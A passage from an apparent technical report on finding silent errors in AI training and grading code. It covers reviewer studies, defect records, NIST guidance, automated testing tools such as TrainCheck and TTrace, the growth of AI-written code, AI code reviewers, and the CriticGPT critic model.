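Reading speed limits how much code reviewers can check. A common rule, based partly on work with students, is to read no more than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the 160-line change takes 48 minutes and a 1,000-line change takes five hours. Few reviewers will spend that long on one change, so most are likely to read a large one much faster. Splitting it up helps if each part makes sense alone, but a fault that depends on two parts is harder to see when they are in separate pull requests.

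In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logging fault. This could mean that careful reading helps, or just that finding a fault and writing a comment about it takes time. Duration made no clear difference for MD5, where the fault is a single word in the code and spotting it depends on knowing what that word means.

In the 2021 experiment, years of professional experience made no significant difference to whether reviewers found the security fault. People who reviewed code often were more likely to find it, as were those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Among the 30 hired developers, too, more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. Knowledge of the particular kind of fault seems to matter more, which is a reason to ask someone who understands gradient clipping to review a change to it, even if a more senior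 engineer is available.

The order in which people read code may also affect what they find. In an experiment with 92 developers, those who read the tests before the main program found more bugs in the tests and the same share of bugs in the main program. Reading the tests first could be useful when reviewing training environments, where the tests are often the grader.

### How much do extra reviewers add?

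An obvious response to a missed fault is to add another reviewer. If each reviewer catches a share p of all faults and their misses are independent, n reviewers together miss a share of

(1 − p)ⁿ

If three reviewers each catch half of all faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.5³, or 12.5%. If they all miss the same faults, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and the group misses 50%. Reviewers could also miss fewer than 12.5% by dividing the work, since two who each catch a different half would together miss nothing.

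Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any easy fault and a 10% chance of catching any hard one. Each reviewer catches half of all faults on average, but three reviewers together miss 0.1% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones, or 36.5% overall.

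At the rates in the table from the 2021 experiment, three reviewers without a security prompt would miss the SQL injection only 4% of the time but the unchecked number 49% of the time. A team would need 13 such reviewers for a 95% chance of catching the unchecked number, which is more than most teams would assign to 145 lines of code.

Giving one reviewer a different task is much more efficient. The next table applies the rates from the 2022 experiment to groups of three reviewers who work separately.

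| Instructions to the three reviewers | Chance that all miss the logged data | Chance that all miss MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| None mention security | 91% | 49% |
| One reviewer looks for security problems | 50% | 24% |
| All three look for security problems | 15% | 6% |

The bottom row looks best only because the table covers a single kind of fault. A team that also worries about wrong signs and faulty settings might do better to assign each reviewer one kind of fault to look for. For a change to reward code, one person could work through a few examples by hand while another checks what text the grader receives.

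Real reviewers are also less independent than the calculation assumes. They usually see the same explanation from the author and can read each other's comments. A reviewer may read a change less carefully after seeing that a respected colleague has approved it. Reviewers can also rely on checks that don't exist. One participant who missed MD5 wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Anthropic and Irregular made the same mistake, with serious consequences, when they misunderstood who had disconnected the test machines from the internet.

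A different method of checking may be less likely than another reader to miss the same faults as the first reviewer. Finifter, a security researcher at Berkeley, found that manual review was more effective than testing a web application from the outside, but that each worked best on different kinds of vulnerability. A team that uses both can catch faults that either method alone would miss.

### Do better-reviewed projects have fewer defects?

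Experiments can measure how many planted faults people find in an hour, but not whether review improves a large project over several years. McIntosh and colleagues looked for evidence of long-term improvement in the records of three open-source projects: Qt, which developers use to build applications, and VTK and ITK, which handle graphics and medical or scientific images. They dropped Android and LibreOffice, where they could link only 2% and 14% of changes to a review.

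For each component (a directory of code), the paper compares the share of changes that were reviewed with the number of defects developers fixed in the six months after a release.

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
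| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Review doesn't guarantee good code, since 87% of the defective components in Qt 5.0.0 had been fully reviewed. But because 90% of all its components had been fully reviewed, the 87% figure is weak evidence of whether review helps. Only Qt 5.1.0 shows a clear advantage for full review. In ITK, the fully reviewed components did worse, perhaps because a directory that nobody changes has nothing to review and is unlikely to gain new defects.

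McIntosh and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that tries to separate the effect of review from other influences, such as a component's size and its earlier defects. In this analysis, better coverage was associated with significantly fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. This nearly reverses the simple comparison, suggesting that the result depends heavily on what the analysis adjusts for.

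Review quality also seemed to matter. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components had more defects when more of their changes went undiscussed. Changes approved only by their author were associated with more defects in one release, and hasty reviews were in another. For Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five extra defects in a typical component where authors had approved at least 84% of changes themselves. The model's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to a whole number, so that 4.1 defects, for example, became 5.

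In *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, McIntosh later extended this work to include reviewers' expertise and found that expertise was also linked to defects. Krutauz and colleagues tried to reproduce the extended analysis with the original Qt data, then repeated it on several releases of Chrome.

The results mostly failed to confirm the link between code review and defects. The full model explained 62% of the variation in defects between components in Qt 5.0, and 61% without the review measures. For Qt 5.1 the figures were 66% and 64%. Discussion length was one of the stronger predictors in Qt but had no significant effect in Chrome. Hasty review was important in one Qt release, but the selection procedure had removed it from the model for the other. Earlier defects, component size and the number of people who had worked on a component were generally better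 predictors than the review measures.

Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures related to one another and found no direct connection between review and later defects. For example, changes without discussion tended to occur in components that already had many defects, and those components went on to have more. The researchers discussed the results with McIntosh, who said he hadn't expected review measures to predict defects better than the traditional ones.

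This is good evidence that the records don't show a reliable effect of review participation, but much weaker evidence that review has no effect. If a company reviewed every change equally well and this removed half of all defects, review would still explain none of the variation between components, because there would be no poorly reviewed components to compare. Chrome is close to this, since it requires review for every change.

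### Why the records can't settle the question

Reviewers probably take more care over code that seems risky, which can make careful review look harmful. Suppose a project has 100 risky components and 100 simple ones, and reviewers carefully review 80 of the risky ones but only 20 of the simple ones.

| | Defective after careful review | Defective after quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Risky components | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
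| Simple components | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All components | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

Careful review reduces defects in both risky and less risky components, but carefully reviewed components have more defects overall because risky components are more likely to get careful review. An analyst who knows which components are risky can correct for this. In practice, riskiness is partly an engineer's judgement, and the records contain only substitutes for it, such as component size and earlier defects.

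The bias can also make review look better than it is. Nine Qt components that handle serial port communication were poorly reviewed and had many defects. Their developers had written much of the code in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review system. The lack of review may have caused the defects, but so may the fact that the code was new and experimental.

Adjusting for more factors doesn't necessarily help. If poor review caused many of a component's earlier defects, and the same weaknesses in the code later cause more, adjusting for earlier defects hides part of the harm that poor review did. Krutauz and colleagues found no direct link, but an indirect one of this sort is still possible. Results for security are also divided. Braz and colleagues' 2021 paper mentions an analysis of more than 3,000 open-source projects in which review reduced security bugs, and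 another of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that contradicts such findings.

A company could get more convincing evidence by giving a randomly chosen half of its changes a second reviewer and counting the defects that later appear in each half. If 2% of changes with one reviewer cause a defect and a second reviewer would lower this to 1.5%, the experiment would need about 10,800 changes in each half. Qt 5.0.0 included 10,163 changes, so a project of that size would need about two releases. A large AI developer could probably finish sooner, but it would need a reliable way to trace each silent error to the change that introduced it.

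### What a reviewer can see in AI software

None of these studies examined machine-learning projects. The planted faults were in ordinary business software, and the projects with review records were a browser and some general-purpose tools. Deciding how far the results apply to reward code or training libraries therefore takes judgement, but the incidents at AI developers show what a reviewer would have needed to know.

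| Fault | What a reviewer needed in order to find it | Was it in the changed code? |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward in GPT-2 | The old code and the intended formula | Yes |
| Average of averages in the loss | An example with batches of different lengths | Yes |
| BLOOM's unclipped gradients | How the software marks duplicate weights | Yes, but it looked reasonable |
| Claude's missing top token | A fault in the chip's compiler | No |
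| Security tests connected to the internet | The partner's network settings | No |

A wrong sign is one of the easier faults to see, particularly in a refactor, where the old and new lines appear side by side and should do the same thing. But the correct sign can depend on whether the program maximises reward or minimises loss, which may be set in another file.

The average-of-averages error shows why reading code may not be enough. The formula sounds correct, but a reviewer who tried it on two batches of different lengths would have found the error in a minute or two. Asking authors to include a small worked example in the pull request would make this check easier. The reviewer should still choose a second example, because an author who forgot about unequal batches will probably choose equal ones.

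To catch the BLOOM error, a reviewer needed to understand the surrounding system well enough to see that a plausible instruction was in the wrong place. Bacchelli and Bird described this difficulty in understanding code at Microsoft. It is probably worse in training code, where the meaning of a line can depend on which of several hundred processors runs it.

Reading the changed lines, however carefully, would not have revealed the compiler fault or the open network connection, but a reviewer can still help by asking what a change assumes. For example, the reviewer might ask "How do we know that the workaround is no longer needed?" or "Who has checked that this machine is offline?" These questions are useful even though answering them requires running the software.

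Review is therefore most valuable where the intended behaviour is clear and can be described on a page, as it can for many graders. It is much less reliable for faults in how components interact, and extra reviewers don't help if none of them can see the other component.

### Official guidance for AI developers

In July 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published Special Publication 800-218A, voluntary guidance on developing AI models. It extends the agency's general advice on secure software, and NIST describes it as a starting point rather than a checklist.

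The guidance asks each organisation to decide whether to use human code review, automated analysis, or both, so a developer could follow this part using automated tools alone. The organisation should then carry out the chosen checks, record every issue and decide what to do about it. Its policies should cover the code for AI models and related components, and it should scan the models for malware and hidden backdoors.

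NIST is stricter about reviewing designs. It asks for both automated checks and review by a qualified person who wasn't involved in the design, and it gives the task high priority. Such a reviewer provides some of the independence that a second reader from the same team may lack. NIST doesn't set a number of reviewers or a maximum size for a change, and the evidence on both is probably too weak to support a precise rule.

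Some of NIST's advice is specific to AI. It advises developers to restrict access to reward models, store them separately from the main model and its data, consider misconfigured data pipelines when assessing risks, and test a model again after retraining it. NIST also acknowledges that ordinary methods for tracking software work for the code that defines a model but not fully for its weights. Because the weights exist only after training, a reviewer can approve every line of the training code without having seen the trained model that people will use.

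The guidance covers only cybersecurity and leaves out the deployment and operation of models. A reversed reward or a miscalculated loss isn't a security vulnerability unless an attacker can exploit it, so a developer could follow every recommendation without being required to check for either. The guidance also doesn't cover errors in serving software or most changes to a live system prompt.

Its advice on what to do after finding a vulnerability would still be useful for other faults. Developers should look for the root cause and then search the rest of the software for similar problems, without waiting for outsiders to report them. Such a search after Anthropic's first leak of reasoning to its reward code might have found the second, larger leak sooner.

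## Automated tests for code whose correct output is unknown

A reviewer who tries a formula on two small batches is already testing it, and software can repeat such a test after every change. It is hard to tell whether the result is right, though, because training code rarely has a complete test oracle, which is a way to check the output for any input. The finished model's accuracy is little help. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) point out in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that even a correctly trained model makes mistakes, so a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the training program has a bug. Nobody can say, either, how accurate a model must be for its training program to count as correct.

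It is often possible to recognise a wrong result without knowing the right one, and the methods below all depend on this.

### Checking known properties

A unit test can check a property that every correct result must have. Suppose a program sorts images into ten categories. Before training, it has no information about the images, so it should give each category a probability of about 0.1, and its loss should be about −ln 0.1, or 2.3. If the loss starts at 9, something is wrong. The last layer's initial weights may be far too large.

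*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of tests that Amazon uses before long training runs. One test fills the model with the value "not a number" before loading a checkpoint, so any weight the loader skips is easy to see. Another trains the model for one step with a learning rate of zero, then converts it to the format the serving software uses. The step can't change any weights, so they should match the original exactly, and any difference must come from the conversion.

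Even the rule that training should change the weights is worth testing. In one set-up that Amazon examined, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values, while the loss looked normal. The program stored weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with so few significant digits that a weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. With the learning rate in use, a typical update was about 0.000005, so the weight rounded back to its old value.

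### Changing the input

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compares the two outputs. A simple one for the arithmetic tutor's grader reverses the sign of any nonzero answer that the grader marked correct. The score should fall from 1 to 0, but the faulty grader gives 1 both times. Because nobody has to work out the right answer, software can run this test on thousands of attempts. The proposed test for leaks of reasoning to a grader is also metamorphic, since it replaces the reasoning and checks that the score stays the same.

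A test of this kind would also have caught the average-of-averages error. The average loss over 100 tokens should not depend on how they are divided into small batches. In the earlier example, the faulty code gives 1.5 for batches of 10 and 90 tokens, but 1.1 for two batches of 50.

Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found an error in GCViT, a model in a popular collection of image software. The test replaces the first image in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the remaining images stay the same. GCViT's outputs changed because the code mixed up the images. The model divides each image into sections and should give each section a summary of its own image. For images A and B with two sections each, the summaries should be in the order A, A, B, B, but the code put them in the order A, B, A, B. The model's predictions for one image therefore depended on which other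 images were in the batch. According to Gwardys, the loss and accuracy curves could not have revealed this.

A program can pass a metamorphic test and still be wrong. For example, a grader that gives every attempt a zero would pass the test for leaked reasoning.

### Comparing two implementations

A differential test gives the same input to two programs that should do the same calculation and compares the outputs. The main difficulty, as in the comparisons of serving software, is rounding. In BF16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the format can't represent 257, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding 1 and 1 first, then adding the result to 256, gives 258. Training software that splits a sum across many processors often adds the numbers in a different order, so programmers have to decide how large a difference the test should allow.

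*TTrace* presents a tool for this problem. It compares a training program that runs on many processors with a simpler version that runs on one. Both versions start with the same weights and data and run for a single step. The tool collects the outputs and gradients of each layer, reassembles the pieces that different processors hold, and calculates

relative error = ‖reference − tested‖ / ‖reference‖

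To set the limit, the test runs the reference version a second time with the inputs altered by about the size of a rounding error. The difference between the two reference runs indicates how much the model magnifies such errors. If this difference is 1% at some layer, rounding is a good explanation for a tested program that is off by 1.3%, but a program that is off by 60% almost certainly has a bug.

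This works only if rounding errors stay small as they pass through the model. The paper shows that in a newly initialised transformer, the standard design for language models, the expected error in the outputs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For gradients, which pass backwards through the model, the upper bound on the error grows by a factor C at each layer. Over 100 layers, the bound grows about 2.7 times if C is 1.01, but nearly 14,000 times if C is 1.1. The method therefore needs stable training, which keeps C close to 1. In the paper's two plotted examples, ordinary rounding caused errors about the size of the number format's basic rounding error, while the bugs caused errors around 100 times that size.

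Comparing individual layers can reveal errors that later layers mask. One bug affected the step that turns tokens into numbers. It caused a large difference between the two versions in the first few layers, but the correct layers that followed reduced it, so comparing only the final outputs might have missed the bug. To find where an error starts, the tool can also give each layer a fresh input, identical in both versions, so that one layer's error doesn't affect the next.

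The tool caught all 11 known silent errors that the researchers reproduced from Nvidia's widely used training library Megatron-LM and a companion library. It also found three new errors when they tried different ways of dividing the work among processors, and Nvidia confirmed all three. The tool took 54 seconds to catch one of the known errors, while the loss curves took 6 hours and 40 minutes to differ by 3%. The researchers could only test known errors that they found in public records and could reproduce, so catching all 11 is weak evidence of how many errors the tool would miss in practice.

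Zhou and colleagues think any limit of this kind is ambiguous, because a difference of 0.0001 can be harmless in one part of a model and a sign of a serious bug in another. Their tool, OpGuard, controls avoidable sources of variation, such as random seeds, and then requires two runs to match in every bit. The first mismatch is strong evidence of an error and indicates where to look. ByteDance has used OpGuard to diagnose 20 errors in its training software, including 11 difficult, long-standing ones. OpGuard needs both runs to round numbers in exactly the same way, but Zhou and colleagues found this was possible more often than they expected, even between some different training libraries.

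Rounding can also cause errors by itself. Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved silent errors in serving software and attributed about 19% to rounding rather than to mistakes in the program's logic. A test that allows for rounding might accept some of these errors.

### When the reference is wrong too

Two programs can produce the same output because they contain the same mistake. Many testing tools run the same PyTorch function on an ordinary processor and on a graphics chip and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues report that this comparison could not have detected 96% of the 31 silent errors their own tool found in PyTorch. For instance, a function that wrongly changes a global setting will do so on either chip. Code review has the same problem when a second reviewer tends to overlook the same faults as the first.

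Wen and colleagues see a similar risk when a training library first supports a new model. Comparing results under two of the library's settings may miss an error, because both settings run the same new code. Amazon therefore compares each part of training with something that the code under test did not produce, such as the developer's original files or a separate calculation.

In September and October 2026, Amazon tested five models with up to three training libraries each and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons of individual parts with a reference were the first to reveal 29 of the silent problems. At least 16 occurred in runs that passed Amazon's checks for stable training. Whole training runs were the first to reveal 21 problems, only one of them silent.

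Some of the silent errors would have had a large effect on a model. The software for one model left out the token that ends a reply, so training would not have taught the model when to stop. When the library loaded another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of certain matrices. The matrices were square, so a check of their dimensions found nothing wrong. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it fell during training, and the run passed the stability checks. An AI agent noticed the mistake while reading the code, and a comparison of gradients confirmed it.

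That comparison runs one training step and calculates the relative error s for each group of layers. The group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂)

F₁ is the difference between two runs of the same unchanged program, and F₂ is the difference between low-precision and high-precision runs of the reference. The limit is four times the larger of the two, so if F₁ is 0.002 and F₂ is 0.005, the limit is 0.02. One bug made some of a model's gradients eight times too large. If a whole group had this fault, s would be 7, far above the limit. Smaller faults are harder to distinguish from rounding error. In the runs that Wen and colleagues examined, correct programs reached up to 3.44 times the larger F, and faulty programs that failed the test reached at least 4.35 times the larger F. This gap is fairly narrow, so a multiple of 4 might cause false alarms or miss errors in other models.

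A reference written by someone else can also contain errors. Amazon's gradient comparison uses Hugging Face's implementations of the models as its reference, with known bugs fixed. Gwardys found three models in Hugging Face's library that ignored the attention mask. The mask should make a model disregard the filler added to short texts, but in these models the filler changed the predictions. Some models have no independent reference. Hugging Face had no version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when Amazon tested it, so the gradient comparison was inconclusive.

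### Rules that should hold at every step

Some tests check a training invariant, a rule that should hold throughout a correct run, so they need no second implementation. For example, copies of the same weight on different processors should always be equal. Checking that rule would have exposed the BLOOM error. But writing such rules by hand is slow, and training libraries change often. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, infers the rules from programs that people believe to be correct.

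It first records the function calls and weights in a few short example runs, storing a fingerprint of each set of weights to save space. Then it proposes possible rules, such as "these two values are equal", "this call always comes before that one" or "this function always changes the weights". For each rule, it looks for conditions that separate the cases where the rule held from those where it didn't.

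Suppose TrainCheck compares 39 pairs of weights on different processors and finds only one pair equal, which was roughly the ratio in the recordings for BLOOM's software. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would discard the rule that such weights are equal. But the library labels the equal pair as copies and the other 38 as slices of larger layers, so TrainCheck keeps the rule and applies it only to copies. If it can't find a condition that separates the two groups, it drops the rule.

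TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step of the fault taking effect. It caught the BLOOM error at the third step of a small reproduction, using a rule inferred from a run on two processors. It missed an error that miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped training early, and another that damaged saved copies of a model. It doesn't track the ordinary numbers and temporary variables that would have revealed these two errors.

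Jiang and colleagues also used TrainCheck to detect six errors whose causes were unknown. They chose these from open reports in which users had already described a symptom, so the results are better evidence that the tool helps with diagnosis than that it finds errors nobody suspects. In one case, a user's model stopped learning when the user moved it to several processors. The rule violations indicated that the optimizer was not updating any weights. The user had set up the optimizer before the library made new copies of the weights, so the optimizer was still attached to the old ones.

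The example programs strongly affect which errors the tool can find. It detected an average of 82% of the 18 errors when given two programs similar to the faulty one, 91% when given two runs of the same program under other settings, and 76% when given five randomly chosen tutorials. One error involved a feature that appeared in only one of the 15 available tutorials, so a random selection would probably have missed it.

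TrainCheck also can't examine code that PyTorch's compiler has rewritten, so it would do little to catch the silent compiler errors that Li and colleagues studied.

### Planting faults to test the tests

If a set of tests never fails, the code may be sound or the tests may be weak. Mutation testing helps to distinguish these cases by adding faults to the code and checking whether the tests catch them, just as the experiments with planted faults checked whether code reviewers did.

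Suppose an engineer has two tests for a training program. One checks that the loss falls after 50 steps on the same batch, and the other checks that frozen weights (those the developer wants to leave unchanged) stay the same. The engineer then plants three faults, one at a time:

- Reversing the sign of the update makes the loss rise, so the first test catches it.
- Training a frozen layer fails the second test.
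- Leaving the last layer out of the updates passes both tests, because the other layers can still learn enough to reduce the loss.

The score is two out of three, and the missed fault suggests a new test, that every weight that isn't frozen should change.

Gwardys used this method to evaluate torchtest2, a tool that runs up to 18 checks on a PyTorch model and a single batch of data. It checks, among other things, the starting loss, whether one image affects another, and whether each weight receives a gradient. After developing the tool on 103 models, Gwardys stopped changing it and tried it on 191 models from unfamiliar families. Software planted faults in these models one at a time.

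The older library torchtest also checks a model after one step. The training monitor checks 100 steps for symptoms such as a loss that doesn't fall. "Memorise one batch" follows the common advice to check that a model can learn a single batch by heart. The table shows the share of planted faults that each method caught.

| Planted fault | torchtest2 | Older torchtest | Training monitor | Memorise one batch |
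|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer is never used | 94% | 76% | 87% | 0% |
| The learning rate is zero | 94% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| A frozen layer is still trained | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The attention mask is ignored | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Initial weights are ten times too large | 16% | 3% | 29% | 0% |
| Training-time randomness stays on during use | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| All planted faults | 78% | 40% | 48% | 22% |

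Testing whether a model can memorise one batch is good at finding faults that stop it from learning, but misses most other faults. torchtest2 scores 0% in the row on randomness partly because the table counts only outright failures. In 70% of those cases, the tool gave a new warning rather than a failure, because developers sometimes leave the randomness on deliberately.

A tool that raised an alarm for every model would catch every planted fault, so Gwardys also ran each tool on the original models and counted only new alarms. Without this correction, the older torchtest would have scored 64% instead of 40%, and the monitor 61% instead of 48%. Those two tools had raised alarms for 24% and 13% of the original models, compared with 6% for torchtest2. Some of these alarms were justified. When Gwardys ran torchtest2 three times on each model, 14 models failed at least once, and eight of those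 findings were correct.

An early version of the testing tool, torchtest2, passed its own tests and a trial on random networks, but then failed 21 of the 103 real models. Investigating these failures uncovered seven faults in the tool itself.

### Why so few real errors were within reach

Gwardys then looked at 28 real PyTorch problems that other researchers had reproduced from the question site Stack Overflow. Of these, 13 caused a crash, which is noticeable without a special tool, and 6 were questions rather than bugs. The remaining 9 were silent errors, but only 3 were in the model itself, where torchtest2 could have detected them. The others included a program that shuffled the images and their labels separately, so they no longer matched.

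The same was true of 3 of the 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had published from their evaluation of TrainCheck. Most of the rest were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the libraries or the communication between processors. These 18 are exactly the errors TrainCheck caught, so they aren't a neutral set for comparing the two tools. But the Stack Overflow bugs, which are unrelated to TrainCheck, gave a similar result.

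Of the silent errors within its scope, Torchtest2 flagged all three from Stack Overflow and both of the TrainCheck errors that Gwardys could recreate. However, only 6 of the 27 silent errors in the two collections (22%) were within its scope. If the tool catches 78% of those, it catches about 17% of the total.

The planted faults gave a much higher figure because Gwardys had chosen kinds of fault that the checks were designed to catch. The tool also flagged all 20 of a set of small programs with typical bugs, but Gwardys, who built the tool, wrote those too. Planted faults are useful for comparing tools that look for the same kinds of error and for finding gaps in a set of tests. A score on them can't predict the share of real errors a tool will catch unless the planted faults resemble the real ones in kind and location. An AI developer could get a more realistic score by planting faults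 from its own past incidents, such as a reversed reward or a grader that receives the model's reasoning.

### Before training or during it

The choice between these tools depends partly on whether a developer already has a correct version of the code to compare against. Someone writing a new model may not have one, while a company updating an established training program probably has an older one.

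| Tool | When it works | What it needs | Cost | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | Before training | A model and one batch | About a second | Unusual but intended designs |
| TTrace | Before training | A trusted version that fits on one processor | 54 seconds in one example | Rounding |
| Plumbline | Before a long run | Independent references | From no training to runs of 100 steps | Rounding |
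| TrainCheck | During training | Several similar programs believed to be sound | Usually under 2% more time | Rules that don't apply to the new program |
| OpGuard | During training or a rerun | A comparable correct run | A second run | Randomness that nobody controlled |

When TrainCheck drew its rules from five or six example programs, fewer than 2% of its checks on other sound programs were false alarms. With two or three examples, fewer than 5% were. False alarms can be much more common when the examples are a poor match for the program being checked. For the user whose model stopped learning, rules from a single unrelated program produced 100 reports, of which 52 were correct. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as reports that the program never used a function the model didn't need.

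Slowdown matters more for tests that run continuously. TrainCheck can infer about 3,000 rules from six programs, so the researchers checked only about 100 of them during training. These checks increased the running time of very small models by as much as 60%, but usually increased that of realistic models by less than 2%. TTrace's tests are brief, but a very large model won't fit on one processor, so developers have to test a smaller version and hope that it runs the same faulty code.

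Unit tests, metamorphic tests and one-step comparisons can all run before training starts, when errors are easiest to fix. Checking invariants requires a running program, but a short trial may be enough. The BLOOM reproduction violated an invariant at its third step, so a trial of a few minutes could have found that error before the main run.

Other faults appear only with particular data or after a long run. In Amazon's tests, nine problems depended on the length of the text, and all nine first appeared in full training runs. The error in ByteDance's faulty kernel appeared only after more than 3,000 steps, so a trial of 1,000 steps would have missed it. Hardware can also fail at any time, so developers need some checks that continue until training ends.

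## AI-written code and AI reviewers

In Amazon's tests, an AI agent found the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b by reading the code. AI does a growing share of code review, and at some companies it also writes most of the code under review. A person may therefore have to approve a change that even its nominal author hasn't read closely.

### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* adds that by the second quarter of 2026 a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

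Anthropic's figures for how much of its code AI writes are claims about its own product, and they depend on what it counts. Around autumn 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that the company-wide average was nearer 50% and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had written no code himself for more than two months, but that is one person's experience.

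### More code for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence of how AI-written code affects review. The study followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months, using records from the company, which took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company reached that target after ten months, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

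| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

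This didn't cause an obvious rise in faults. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but they are weak evidence about silent errors, because people revert a change only after connecting it with a problem. Safer changes may also have been more likely to be labelled as AI-written.

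AI-written changes seem to take more effort to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that AI-written pull requests attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. They found no increase in rounds of review, but *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

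Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples and found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI-written ones. Evidence about AI-written code dates quickly, though, and the models they tested are now well out of date.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Participants who had reviewed code before AI started writing it compared code review before and after that change.

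| Problem | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix. Another said that he used to read a trusted colleague's code less rigorously, but now had to treat every pull request as if an intern had written it, because he couldn't tell how much the colleague had checked.

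AI seems to write fuller descriptions of code changes than many people bother to, which is a real improvement (last row of the table). But a clear description of what a change is supposed to do can make it easier for a reviewer to miss that the code does something else.

### How an AI reviewer works

Early automated reviewers received only the changed lines. Current ones usually get a copy of the whole repository, the change, and its title and description. They can search files, read the project's history and run code. They then list suspected faults, ranked by severity, and a person decides what to do about them.

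Suppose an agent reviews the punctuation fix for the arithmetic tutor. It reads the new line, searches the tasks for answers that contain punctuation, and finds some negative numbers. It then runs the grader with 7 as the submitted answer to a task whose correct answer is −7, sees that the grader accepts it, and reports the example. A person can confirm this finding in seconds, which isn't true of a comment that the line "may not handle all edge cases".

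Agents rarely run the code they review. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what agents using ten different models did during reviews, and found that 75% of their steps were reading and searching and 8% were running code. The six leading models opened the file that contained the bug 96% of the time and commented on that file 80% of the time, but identified the bug only 56% of the time. Most of the bugs they missed were therefore in code they had already read.

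Misleading text explains some of these failures. In one task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both stated the behaviour the author intended. In another task, an agent assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it.

Some systems divide the work among several AI reviewers. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a tool that the company GA technologies built for its own developers. One reviewer works from the code alone, another consults outside sources, and a third picks the relevant rules from a collection the company maintains. All of them start without the conversation in which the author's AI agent worked on the code. Kleene withholds some of their comments, and the author deals with the rest before a colleague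 sees the change.

Filtering review comments can remove correct ones that concern code the filter wasn't given. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) presents a tool that discards a comment only if the code change contradicts it, so the tool keeps warnings about other files.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI tested an early AI reviewer called CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). CriticGPT was meant to help the people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training, because if they missed a bug, the next model could be trained to repeat it.

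Most of ChatGPT's answers had no serious known fault, so the researchers paid contractors to add subtle bugs. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to score well on that model.

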